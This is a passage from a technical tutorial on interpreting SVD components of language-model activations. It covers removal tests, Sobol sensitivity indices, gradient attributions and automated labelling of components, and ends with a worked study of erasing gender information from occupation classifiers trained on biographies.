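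Removing component 1 lowers the loss because the head adds 1 to the logit for women and subtracts 1 for men. This makes two correct answers more confident and two less confident, and the lost confidence raises log loss more than the gain lowers it. The result depends on the mix of texts. If 90% of the nurses were women and 90% of the surgeons were men, the head's gender adjustment would usually help, and removing component 1 would raise the loss from 0.047 to 0.079. Accuracy would stay at 100%. The Sobol index would stay at 0.14 because it doesn't use the correct labels.

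Accuracy is the coarsest measure because it changes only when a logit crosses zero, but it is still the right one when the practical concern is how many decisions change. Loss is sensitive to smaller effects. To measure change without labels, an analyst can compare the whole predicted distribution before and after removal, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

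Xu shows how much a ranking by size can differ from a ranking by effect. Xu applies SVD to a weight matrix instead of activations, using the unembedding, which turns the final hidden state into one logit per token. In ten open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, Xu removed the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, which the matrix amplifies least. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the prediction and the loss several times as much.

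This happens because a prediction depends mostly on the gaps between the scores of a few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the gap between "cup" and "glass" can reverse the choice, while a much larger change among thousands of implausible tokens does not affect it. The weakly amplified directions account for a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates. The extra loss also varies a lot between documents, and a tenth of them account for most of it.

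Xu then removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the directions, lowest-ranked first. Ranking them by singular value raised the loss more than random removal did in every model. Ranking the same directions by their estimated effect on the prediction raised the loss less than random removal in all ten models at 10% and 20%. A third ranking, which also accounted for how much the hidden states vary along each direction, raised it even less in most models. Similarly, component 1 in the running example has the larger scores, but component 2 has the larger weight in the head. The effect on the logit depends on the product of score and weight, which is $5 \times 0.2 = 1$ for component 1 and $2.5 \times 1 = 2.5$ for component 2.

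### Frozen and retrained heads

After removing a component, the analyst can either run the original head on the edited activations (a frozen head) or train a new head on them (a retrained head). If a frozen head does worse, that head was using the component. If a retrained head does worse, the edited activations no longer hold the information in a form the new head can learn to use.

Suppose the layer has a third coordinate that the original head ignores. Its value is 0 for surgeons. For nurses it is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, among women and men alike. It is uncorrelated with the other two coordinates, so the SVD returns it as component 3. Now remove component 2:

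- The frozen head gets 50% of occupations right.
- A new linear head can put a threshold on component 3 and catch the nurses at +1, which gets it to 75%.
- A small neural network can learn that any value other than zero means "nurse", and gets 100%.

The frozen result shows that the original head depended on component 2, but not that occupation had been erased. The retrained results depend on how flexible the new head is, so Jourdan and colleagues use a network with a hidden layer of 128 units in *TaCo*, since a linear classifier may not be able to do the task once components are removed.

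The two tests can also differ in the other direction. Removing component 1 doesn't lower the frozen occupation head's accuracy, but it lowers the accuracy of a head trained to predict gender from 100% to 50%. The activations contained plenty of information about gender that the occupation head barely used.

Scoring 20 components on two tasks by retraining would require 40 new heads, and differences between training runs would blur small effects. *TaCo* avoids this by training one gender classifier on the unedited activations and scoring every component with the Sobol index. These scores measure how much that particular classifier uses each component, so a component that duplicates information available elsewhere can score low, just as component 3 in the example scores zero with the original head even though every nurse can be identified from it. After choosing and deleting components, Jourdan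 and colleagues train new classifiers to test what information remains.

Removal scores can understate a component's importance when the frozen head includes many layers, because later layers sometimes compensate for the missing component (self-repair). This doesn't happen when the head is a single linear layer.

### One at a time or several together

Removing one component at a time while keeping the others in place gives each component its own score. Cumulative removal takes components out in sequence without restoring any, and performance is plotted after each step.

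The measured effect of removing a component depends on the order of removal. In the running example, removing component 1 first lowers the log loss by about 0.04, from 0.116 to 0.079. Removing it after component 2 lowers the loss by 0.12, from 0.813 to 0.693. The drop is larger because, without component 2, the head has only the gender lean left, and its predictions are wrong half the time with some confidence.

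Cumulative curves are mainly useful for checking a ranking. Fel and colleagues (2023) define C-Deletion, which sets the components' coefficients to zero, from most to least important, and records the area under the output curve. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. C-Insertion starts with all components removed and adds them back. A third measure, C-μFidelity, removes random groups of components and correlates the fall in output with each group's summed importance.

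Jourdan and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests in *COCKATIEL* on a sentiment classifier for film reviews, using ten sets of 10,000 reviews. Removing components in the order given by their Sobol indices reduced the output faster than removing them in random order, and much faster than removing them in reverse order. This supports the ranking as a whole, but gives little evidence about whether, say, the fourth component belongs above the fifth.

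A more basic weakness of removing components one at a time is that it can miss redundancy. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, give the example of a face in which covering an eye or the mouth barely affects the classifier, but covering both affects it a lot. The same can happen with components. If a non-linear head outputs the larger of two components' contributions, and each contribution equals 1, removing either component leaves the output at 1. Both components therefore score zero, even though removing them together lowers the output to 0.

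Testing every combination would catch such cases, but 20 components have more than a million combinations. The total Sobol index samples them instead.

### The total Sobol index

The method draws a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 for each component, independently and with every value equally likely. It then multiplies each score by its number, rebuilds the activation and runs the head $c$:

$$Y = c\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{r} M_i\, s_i\, v_i\right).$$

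These random numbers are called masks. A mask of 1 keeps the component whole, 0 removes it and 0.5 halves it. The text and the head stay fixed, so $Y$ varies only because the masks do, and its variance can be divided among them. To do this, we write $Y$ as a sum of pieces:

$$Y = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i(M_i) + \sum_{i<j} \phi_{ij}(M_i, M_j) + \dots$$

The first piece, $\phi_0$, is the average output. Each $\phi_i$ is how much knowing $M_i$ alone changes the expected output, and each $\phi_{ij}$ is the further change from knowing $M_i$ and $M_j$ together, beyond their separate effects. Larger groups of masks have pieces defined the same way, up to the group of all $r$ masks. These pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $Y$.

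The first-order index of component $i$ is the variance of $\phi_i$ divided by the variance of $Y$. The total index uses the variance of every piece that involves $M_i$. There is no need to compute the pieces separately. If we fix all the masks except $M_i$, the pieces without $M_i$ become constants, and any variance left comes from pieces that include it. Averaging this leftover variance over the settings of the other masks, written $M_{\sim i}$, gives

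$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

For the head that outputs the larger of two contributions, $Y$ is the larger of $M_1$ and $M_2$. Its variance is 1/18, and the average leftover variance for either mask is 1/30. Each component therefore has a total index of 0.6, whereas one-at-a-time removal gave it a score of zero. Each first-order index is 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 comes from the interaction. Both total indices include that 0.2, so they sum to 1.2.

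A linear head has no interactions, and the index becomes much simpler. Write $c_i = s_i\,(w\cdot v_i)$ for component $i$'s contribution to the logit. Then $Y$ is a constant plus $\sum_i M_i c_i$, and each mask has variance 1/12, so

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{c_i^2/12}{\sum_j c_j^2/12} = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}.$$

For text 1, the contributions are 1 and 2.5, so the indices are $1/7.25 = 0.14$ and $6.25/7.25 = 0.86$. The other three biographies have the same indices because their contributions differ only in sign, and squaring removes the sign. With a linear head, an analyst who scores the logit can compute the indices this way and has no reason to sample masks. Indices for the probability include interactions because the probability is a nonlinear function of the logit.

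The index measures only relative influence, so multiplying all of a head's weights by ten would leave every index unchanged. It also can't distinguish a component that helps from one that hurts. The masks scale scores towards zero, so on uncentred activations the choice between zero and the average as the baseline matters here too. *COCKATIEL* sets the baseline to zero, though its formula allows any value.

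#### Estimating it

For a non-linear head, Jourdan and colleagues estimate the index in *COCKATIEL* with a formula known as the Jansen estimator. We draw two tables of masks, $P$ and $Q$, each with $N$ rows and one column per component. For component $i$, we copy $P$ and replace its $i$-th column with the one from $Q$, and call the result $P^{(i)}$. Row $n$ of $P$ and row $n$ of $P^{(i)}$ then differ only in how much of component $i$ they keep. The estimate is

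$$\hat S_{T_i} = \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[Y(P_n) - Y(P^{(i)}_n)\right]^2}{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(Y)}.$$

The factor of one half is there because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice their variance.

The standard procedure runs the head $N(r+2)$ times per text, once for each row of $P$, of $Q$ and of the $r$ mixed tables. Fel and colleagues used $N = 32$ in their 2023 experiments. With 20 components, that means 704 runs per text, while removing the components one at a time takes 21, including one run with nothing removed. Using 704 runs is practical when the head is a small classifier, but much less so when it contains half of a large language model.

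*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight estimators outside neural networks, on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs, using 10 to 1,000 runs. Jansen's estimator was among the most accurate both for ranking the inputs and for estimating their true total-order indices.

*COCKATIEL* and *TaCo* also use quasi-random masks, which cover the range of possible values more evenly than ordinary random numbers and usually need fewer runs. Puy and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary random sampling can do better when high-order interactions matter. An analyst can repeat the estimate with new masks to check whether the components' ranking stays the same.

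### Gradient shortcuts

A gradient measures how fast the output changes with each activation. Its dot product with $v_i$ is the slope of the output along component $i$, the quantity Kim and colleagues use to test concept vectors. One backward pass through the head gives the slopes for all the components.

A steep slope matters little if the text has almost none of the component. Gradient × input therefore multiplies the slope by the score:

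$$g_i = s_i\,\bigl(\nabla c(a)\cdot v_i\bigr).$$

This is the change that removal would cause if the output changed linearly between the current activation and the edited one. The output of a linear head does, so $g_i$ equals the contribution $c_i$ exactly.

Gradient × input can be far off when the output is curved. In the running example, the head gives text 1 a 97.1% probability of "nurse", close to the maximum, where the logistic curve is almost flat. Gradient × input predicts that removing component 2 would lower the probability by 7 percentage points, but it actually falls by 24, to 73.1%. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at many points between the baseline and the current scores. Fel and colleagues use 30 points.

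They also prove that if the head is linear and the output is one class's logit, four methods achieve the best possible results on C-Deletion, C-Insertion and C-μFidelity: gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion (removing components one at a time) and RISE, which averages the output over random masks that leave the component whole.

The proof uses the fact that the logit is a constant plus the sum of the contributions $c_i$, so removing a group of components lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their contributions. Removing the $k$ components with the largest contributions therefore lowers it the most for any $k$, which makes greedy removal from the largest contribution down optimal at every step. Any method that sorts components by $c_i$ produces this order. For C-μFidelity, the correlation is 1 whenever the importance scores are a positive multiple of $c_i$, with or without a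 constant added.

The Sobol index isn't on the list because it ignores the sign of a component's contribution. In the running example, component 1 contributes +1 to the "nurse" logit for text 2, the woman surgeon, and component 2 contributes −2.5. Removing component 1 lowers the logit from −1.5 to −2.5, while removing component 2 raises it to +1. The Sobol index ranks component 2 first because its contribution is larger in magnitude, even though removing component 1 is the way to lower the logit.

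The theorem proves that a ranking is optimal only for a single example, judged by the change in a logit. It doesn't cover accuracy or loss over a dataset, or show that the components are meaningful. Fel and colleagues stress that the result holds only for the penultimate layer, since the proof depends on the head being linear. The gender classifier in *TaCo* has a hidden layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and its components may interact. The Sobol index may be worth the extra computation in such cases.

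Even the last step of a language model isn't quite linear, because the final hidden state is normalised before the unembedding. Removing one component therefore changes the scale of all the others. Xu holds the scale fixed to make the step linear, then repeats the measurements with the scale recomputed. Removing the directions still affects the prediction and the loss more than removing random ones does. An analyst who wants to rely on the theorem can avoid the issue by decomposing the activations after normalisation.

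### Ranking and removal in an image classifier

*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* combined these methods for the image classifier Inception V3 in 2023. After the SVD, it ranked the components separately for each class. It computed gradient × input for every image, averaged over the images in the class, subtracted the average for all other classes and divided by the standard deviation in those classes. A component ranked high if it contributed unusually strongly to that class.

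These averages keep the sign of each contribution, so positive and negative contributions can cancel, unlike in squared measures such as the Sobol index. For the nurses in the running example, component 1 contributes +1 for the woman and −1 for the man, which average to zero, while component 2 contributes 2.5 for both. The Sobol index of component 1 is still 0.14 for each nurse.

The paper first tests the ranking by covering the parts of each image where a component is most active. Covering the regions for the top component cut accuracy by at least 80% in nearly 400 of the 1,000 classes, and covering those for the top five raised that number to 962. But images with missing patches are unlike the training data, which could explain some of the drop. The second test therefore works inside the network and compares the top five directions with a random control.

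| | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 92.0% | 76.2% |
| Top five directions removed | 78.5% | 67.6% |
| Random weights set to zero | 89.0% | 73.4% |

On the test images, removing the top directions lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, and the random control lowered it by 2.8. The difference of 5.8 points is the better estimate of the effect of choosing directions by rank. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

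The paper tests a direction by finding the coordinates where it has its largest entries and setting the matching weights to zero, rather than by projecting the direction out. For the top component of the class "lionfish", this meant zeroing 204 of 2,048 weights. This leaves part of the direction in place and disturbs every other direction that uses those coordinates. In the running example, the gender direction (0.8, 0.6) has its largest entry in the first coordinate, so the method would zero the head's first weight. The logits would become 4.6, 0.92, −0.92 and −4.6, and accuracy would fall to 50%, even though removing the gender direction itself leaves all four predictions correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the selected coordinates matter more than random ones, but weaker evidence about the five directions themselves.

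## Finding out what a component stands for

Removing a component shows how much a prediction depends on it, but not what it represents. The analyst has only the direction $v$, a list of several hundred numbers. To interpret it, they can read the texts that score high or low on it, edit a text and see how the score changes, or work out which words the direction makes the model more likely to produce. A language model can then write a label from any of this evidence.

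### Reading both ends

The simplest method is to sort the texts by score and read some from each end. In the running example, the two women score highest on component 1 and the two men score lowest, so reading both ends leads to the label "gender". The sign of a component is arbitrary, so an analyst who read only the top texts would call this one "women" or "men" depending on which sign the routine returned.

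The two ends of a component might be unrelated, with legal contracts at one end and recipes at the other, or one end might have a few odd texts and the other nothing distinctive. It is safer to label each end separately and combine the labels only if one idea covers both. Many labelling tools use only the high end because they were designed for NMF or sparse autoencoders, whose scores are never negative. With SVD, the analyst has to run such a tool twice, reversing the sign of every score the second time.

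If the activation matrix has a row for every token, the analyst can also list the words or short phrases with the highest and lowest scores, an option Poché and colleagues include in Interpreto. A list such as "she, her, actress" is quick to read, but this method is less useful when the score depends on context, because the same word can score high in one sentence and low in another. If a component's score varies with tone or position in the sentence, the listed words may have nothing obvious in common.

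### The interpretability illusion

A common theme in a component's top texts is weaker evidence than it seems. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that a neuron can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The same illusion arises for directions that combine many neurons, so it applies to SVD components too.

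Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the narrow range of sentences in any one dataset. If similar sentences have similar activations, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another. Those sentences vary with the dataset, so the same direction could seem to mean one thing in film reviews and another in news articles. An analyst can check for this by also reading the top texts from a second dataset and the top texts for a few random directions.

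### Masking words

Reading whole texts doesn't show which words are responsible for a score. In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan and colleagues find out by masking the words one at a time:

1. Run the text through the model up to the chosen layer and compute its coefficient on the component.
2. Replace one word with zeros in the input, run the text again and recompute the coefficient, keeping the component's direction fixed.
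3. Subtract the second coefficient from the first to get the word's influence.
4. Repeat for every word and every component, then colour each word according to the component it influences most, with darker shades for stronger influence.

*COCKATIEL* uses NMF, so each coefficient requires solving a small optimisation problem. With SVD, the coefficient is simply the score, and the influence of word $j$ in text $x$ is

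$$\phi_j = \bigl(h(x) - h(x_{-j})\bigr)\cdot v,$$

where $x_{-j}$ is the text with that word masked. A positive value means that the word raises the score. Each word requires another run through the first part of the model.

Masking can miss the influence of words that duplicate one another. Suppose a biography contains both "she" and "her", and either word alone gives it a score of 5 on the gender component. Masking just one leaves the score at 5, so neither appears to have any influence. Masking whole clauses, which *COCKATIEL* also allows, catches some of these cases but shows less precisely which words matter. When masking does change the score, some of the change may come from the gap in the text rather than the loss of the word's meaning.

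This method outputs a set of highlighted texts, and someone still has to name the component. Jourdan and colleagues named the components of a film-review classifier by hand, using names such as "boring/stupid movie" and "technically good/interesting movie". They acknowledge that someone else might choose different names.

The researchers tested the components against human annotations of beer reviews. The classifier had learned only to predict whether a beer's overall rating was above 3 out of 5, but annotators had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste in 994 reviews. For each aspect, they picked whichever of the 20 components best located the marked passages. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, was 47. The best rival method, which requires training a new model, scored 41.

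The match was much better for appearance (69) than for palate (32). These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best component for each aspect using the same reviews they scored it on. The test is decent evidence that some components match categories people use. It doesn't check the hand-written names, and there was no user study.

### Projecting the direction onto the vocabulary

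The methods so far look at what raises a component's score. Another approach is to look at what the component does to the output. For models that generate text, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, apply the unembedding matrix $W_U$ directly to the direction, after the model's final normalisation step:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v).$$

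Each entry of $w$ estimates how strongly the component promotes or suppresses one token. Sorting the entries gives lists of the most promoted and most suppressed tokens, and flipping the sign of $v$ essentially swaps the two lists. This requires one matrix multiplication and no input texts. In a classifier with a linear head, the same calculation gives the component's weight in each label's logit.

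The projection works less well in early layers, since it ignores what the later layers do. It also can't describe a component that doesn't correspond to particular words, such as one that tracks a token's position.

A label based on a component's inputs can differ from one based on its outputs. In the paper, a feature is either a direction from a sparse autoencoder or a neuron. One feature responds to sentences about competition in business and promotes words about war. Together these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither the inputs nor the outputs would reveal alone. The researchers compared the two kinds of label for 100 features, using only labels that had passed their tests. The labels were similar for 41% of features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, they either described complementary aspects of the feature or differed in how general they were.

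Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels describe a feature's effect on output. They amplified the feature while the model wrote text, then asked a second language model to pick out that text from three sets using only the label. For one group of features in Gemma-2-2B, it picked correctly 57% of the time with labels from the vocabulary projection and 49% with labels from the texts that most activate the feature, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels from those texts usually did better at predicting which inputs activate a feature, and combining the two kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests.

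*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that can be explained only by its effect on the output. Amplifying it makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Removal experiments also measure an effect on the output, so if a component ranks high on removal, a label based only on the texts that activate it most may leave out the effect that explains its rank.

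### Asking a language model for a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced large-scale automatic labelling, using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL from the texts that activated each one most strongly. Paulo and colleagues give the labelling model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and ask for a short description. They estimate the cost at $200 per million features.

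The label depends heavily on which excerpts the model is given. When Paulo and colleagues gave it only the top examples, it wrote specific labels that described those examples well but missed many weaker ones. When they sampled examples from the whole range of activation strengths, the labels covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

Poché and colleagues warn that, depending on the prompt, labels can be too general to tell components apart or too specific to act on. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with a structured language for describing patterns. The resulting labels are as accurate as free-text ones, and shorter and more consistent.

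Having the labelling model test its own labels can also improve them. OpenAI reports that scores rose after asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the labels in light of the neurons' activations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) automates this loop. For each candidate label, an agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the model and revises the label where it fails. In one case, the first label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the revised labels identified informal French as what mainly activated the feature. If several unrelated labels fit about equally well, the system reports all of them.

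A revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the labelling model. These rates alone are weak evidence that revision helps, because each original label was compared with up to four revised ones. With four revised labels, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good.

### Reliable only in the tail

Even a label that fits the top texts may describe the rest poorly. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied directions for known concepts, using text and images where annotators had marked each concept. Many of the marked tokens scored no higher than unrelated ones. In one image dataset, at most about 40% of the marked tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept.

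The highest scores were much more reliable. For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold so high that only 5–10% of the marked tokens exceeded it. A lower threshold caught more marked tokens but produced too many false alarms. Such a strict threshold can work because a text counts as containing the concept if even one token exceeds it.

On three text datasets, using each text's highest-scoring token gave F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.70. The best alternative, using a single summary token, gave 0.35 to 0.58, and averaging over all the tokens gave 0.28 to 0.52. Averaging activations over a text before running the SVD may therefore dilute the clearest evidence of a concept.

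Goldberg and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information. They prove that, in a simplified model, attention aligned with a concept can widen the gaps between high scores faster than the gaps between ordinary scores. The pattern did not hold for sparse autoencoder features, for which detection was about equally good across a range of thresholds. The experiments didn't include SVD components, so it is unknown whether the same 5–10% range applies to them.

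Removing an SVD component changes the activations of every text with a nonzero score on it, including texts in the middle of the range. If the component's label fits only texts with extreme scores, it describes only part of what the analyst removed.

### Testing the label

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) sorts methods for evaluating labels into five families. Researchers can have a language model predict activations from the label, check whether inputs that match the label activate the component, or check whether changing the component affects the output as the label implies. They can also measure how similar the label is to a known correct answer, or ask people to judge the label.

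Predicting activations is the most common automated test, and early labels did badly on it. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activation on every token from the neuron's label, then compared the predictions with the real values. Feldhus and Kopf point out that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a correlation of at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited labels from the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons. The labels' precision was 0.64, so about a third of the activations predicted from them didn't occur.

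Paulo and colleagues use tests that need less compute. In detection, a language model reads the label and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature. Across 81 labels, the correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.59 for detection scores. By drawing the activating excerpts equally from ten bands of activation strength, they found that labels written from top examples become less accurate as the activations get weaker.

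These tests need adapting for SVD, because nearly every text has a nonzero score and both ends of the range can be meaningful. The analyst can take texts that were not used to compute the components or write the label, sort them by score into ten equal groups, and draw the same number from each. A person or language model then reads the label and rates where each text falls between the two ends, without seeing the scores. If the label is good, the ratings should correlate with the real scores, both across the whole range and within the middle groups.

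A poor label can look perfect if it is tested only on the texts with the highest and lowest scores. Suppose a label correctly identifies the texts in the top and bottom tenths but is useless for the other 80%. If we use it to predict whether each text scores above or below the median, it gets 100% on those two tenths. On all the texts, it gets $0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 50\% = 60\%$, only slightly better than guessing.

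A test of a component's label needs a baseline, such as ratings based on another component's label, and a second dataset to guard against the interpretability illusion. Human raters needn't be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cut the estimated cost of a large study of image-model neurons from $108,000 to $720 by choosing more informative examples and combining the ratings more efficiently.

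A label that predicts a component's scores on texts may still not explain the component's effect on the output. Feldhus and Kopf note that most automated measures are correlational and call for more tests that intervene on the model. An analyst who has already run a removal experiment can compare the drop in performance on texts at the two ends of the score range with the drop on texts in the middle. If most of the drop comes from the middle, where the label doesn't predict the scores, the label doesn't explain why the component matters.

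## A worked study: gender and occupation in biographies

*TaCo* applies the whole procedure to language models that predict people's occupations. The aim is to edit the activations so that a classifier can no longer predict a person's gender from them, while keeping the occupation predictions about as accurate as before. Jourdan and colleagues released the first version in December 2023 and revised it in 2024, adding another model and a comparison with rival methods. Jourdan's thesis, defended in June 2024, contains an intermediate version.

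### The biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built the dataset for *Bias in Bios* (2019). They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept biographies from the 28 most frequent occupations and removed the first sentence of each, so a model has to infer the occupation from the rest. Their copy has 397,340 biographies, ranging from 118,400 of professors to 1,406 of rappers. Jourdan and colleagues report about 440,000 in their copy and call them LinkedIn biographies, though they come from the wider web.

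De-Arteaga and colleagues took each person's gender from the pronouns in the text, so any component that tracks pronouns will predict the gender label very well. The labels also allow only two genders.

The original study measured bias with the gap in true positive rates. For nurses, this is the share of female nurses the classifier labels correctly minus the share of male nurses it labels correctly. The gap tended to favour whichever gender was more common in the occupation. Across three types of classifier, its correlation with the share of women in the occupation was between 0.82 and 0.86. Deleting first names and pronouns narrowed the gaps, but the correlation was still between 0.71 and 0.74. Other words evidently indicate gender too, which is a reason to edit the activations instead of the text.

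### Ranking components for two targets

In their main experiment, Jourdan and colleagues train RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, to predict occupations, and reduce its activations to 20 components with SVD. They compute two total Sobol indices for each component, one using a network trained to predict gender and one using the model's own occupation head. They then delete components one after another, starting with the highest ratio of gender index to occupation index, and train new heads for both tasks after each deletion.

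*TaCo* numbers the components in this deletion order. Component 1 is removed first and does not necessarily have the largest singular value.

The ratio ignores how large the indices are. A component with indices of 1% for gender and 0.1% for occupation would be removed before one with 32% and 5%, even though removing it would have almost no effect. A component that matters a lot for both tasks is removed late, and its gender information stays in the activations until then.

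In the thesis, both indices are calculated from the gap between the head's two largest logits. With only two genders, this gap measures how confident the network is, not which gender it predicts. If masking a component changes the output from confidently "woman" to equally confidently "man", the index reflects only the temporary drop in confidence between the two.

### Accuracy after removal

The RoBERTa results, averaged over five runs, are as follows.

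| Activations | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No components removed | 96% | 86.4% |
| Component 1 removed | 82.3% | 86.3% |
| Components 1 to 4 removed | 79.4% | 86.3% |
| Nothing removed, but gendered words neutralised in the texts | 79.8% | 86% |

For the last row, Jourdan and colleagues replaced every first name with "Sam" and swapped gendered words for neutral ones before training the model. Deleting one component achieves most of the same effect, and deleting four slightly exceeds it.

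Because the heads are retrained, the 13.7-point fall in gender accuracy means that the gender head could not recover the lost accuracy from the other 19 components. It doesn't show that the occupation model had been using gender. Occupation accuracy fell by 0.1 points, or about 90 people in a test set of roughly 88,000, which suggests that the model mostly hadn't used gender, at least through component 1. This average could still hide a change for some groups, such as male nurses, and lower gender accuracy doesn't guarantee smaller gaps in true positive rates.

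Further deletions keep lowering gender accuracy, while occupation accuracy holds until about a dozen components have gone. The thesis recommends stopping at 13. At that point only seven components are left, and a new head can still tell 28 occupations apart about as well as before. This is surprising given the Sobol indices. Component 8 has an occupation index of 12%, yet losing it costs no noticeable accuracy. A retrained head can fall back on whatever the others duplicate. (A run that deleted components in random order would show how much of the result is due to the ranking and how much to this duplication.)

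Gender accuracy can't fall all the way to chance without some cost, because occupation is itself a clue to gender. Someone who knows only a person's occupation $y$ does best by guessing the more common gender $g$ in that occupation, and is right with probability

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_g P(g \mid y).$$

Guessing gender from occupation alone is right 62% of the time in this dataset. It would be right 90% of the time if 90% of nurses were women and 90% of surgeons were men, as in the variant of the running example. Activations that identify every occupation perfectly must therefore allow at least 62% gender accuracy. The real model identifies occupation correctly about 86% of the time, so its floor may be a little lower. After four deletions, gender accuracy is still 17 points above 62%, so the activations retain a good deal of gender information that occupation doesn't account for.

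How much gender information there is to remove depends on the model. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, behaved much like RoBERTa. DeBERTa's activations contained little to begin with, and neutralising the words in the texts gave no improvement. Deleting 12 components still lowered gender accuracy without hurting occupation accuracy.

For DistilBERT, Jourdan tried both 18 and 20 components and reports that SciPy's `svds` produced different components depending on the number requested. In theory, the first 18 components of a 20-component SVD should match the 18-component SVD, apart from signs and order. If they differ by more than that, either the routine hasn't converged or some singular values are nearly equal, and in both cases it is risky to give a component a lasting name.

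### Components 1, 8 and 19

To interpret the components, Jourdan and colleagues masked words with the *COCKATIEL* procedure and looked for a theme in the words that mattered most.

| Model and component | Gender index | Occupation index | Words and biographies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 1 | 32% | 5% | "she", "his" and other explicit gender words |
| RoBERTa, 8 | 16% | 12% | occupations dominated by one gender, such as dietitian and software engineer |
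| RoBERTa, 19 | 12% | 33% | professors |
| DistilBERT, 1 | 36.5% | 6.6% | "he", "she", and some occupations such as nurse and surgeon |
| DistilBERT, 10 | 12.4% | 13.6% | gender-imbalanced occupations, and some common balanced ones |
| DistilBERT, 18 | 16.6% | 37.5% | occupations in general, mainly professor and physician |

The RoBERTa components are easy to interpret. Pronouns indicate gender but carry almost no information about occupation. Dietitians are 93% women and software engineers 16%, so a component that identifies such jobs helps with both tasks. Professors make up almost 30% of the dataset and are 45% women, so identifying them helps mostly with occupation.

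The indices fit this explanation less well for the components ranked last. Jourdan and colleagues call 12% a low gender importance for component 19, but if 20 components didn't interact, their indices would average 5%. In DistilBERT, component 18 has a higher gender index than component 10, which supposedly mixes gender and occupation. Component 18 comes last in the deletion order only because its occupation index is even higher than its gender index. Balanced occupations can't explain its gender index, but the component may also separate men from women within an occupation.

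There is some evidence that DistilBERT's activations encode gender partly within each occupation. Jourdan plotted them with UMAP, which reduces many dimensions to a two-dimensional map while trying to keep neighbours together. The biographies clustered by occupation, except that physicians formed two clusters, one of men and one of women. Attorneys also divided visibly by gender. Such maps can exaggerate separations. If the split is real, the direction from male to female physicians may differ from the one for attorneys, and a single global gender component would then miss some of the gender information.

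The components' names are based on highlighted words in hand-picked biographies, and the DistilBERT themes overlap. Of the six components, component 1 of RoBERTa has the best evidence for its name, because the highlighted words, the high gender index and the large fall in gender accuracy all point to gender. Still, "explicit gender words" fits the evidence more closely than "gender".

### INLP, RLACE and LEACE

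Concept erasure methods remove a concept from a model's activations. In the revision, Jourdan and colleagues compare *TaCo* with three of these methods on RoBERTa, DistilBERT, DeBERTa and T5. All three use the gender labels to find what to remove, whereas SVD computes its directions without using any labels.

- INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it relies on, trains another on the result, and repeats.
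- RLACE sets up a contest, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes as an adversarial game. A linear classifier tries to recover gender, and a linear edit that may remove only a limited number of dimensions tries to stop it.
- LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that brings their covariance with the gender label to zero. No training loop is necessary, because the solution has a formula.

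With two genders, zero covariance means women and men have the same average activation. In the running example, the women average (4, 3) and the men (−4, −3), so LEACE removes the direction (0.8, 0.6). INLP and RLACE would find the same direction, which is also component 1 of the SVD. The methods give different results when gender doesn't line up with one component.

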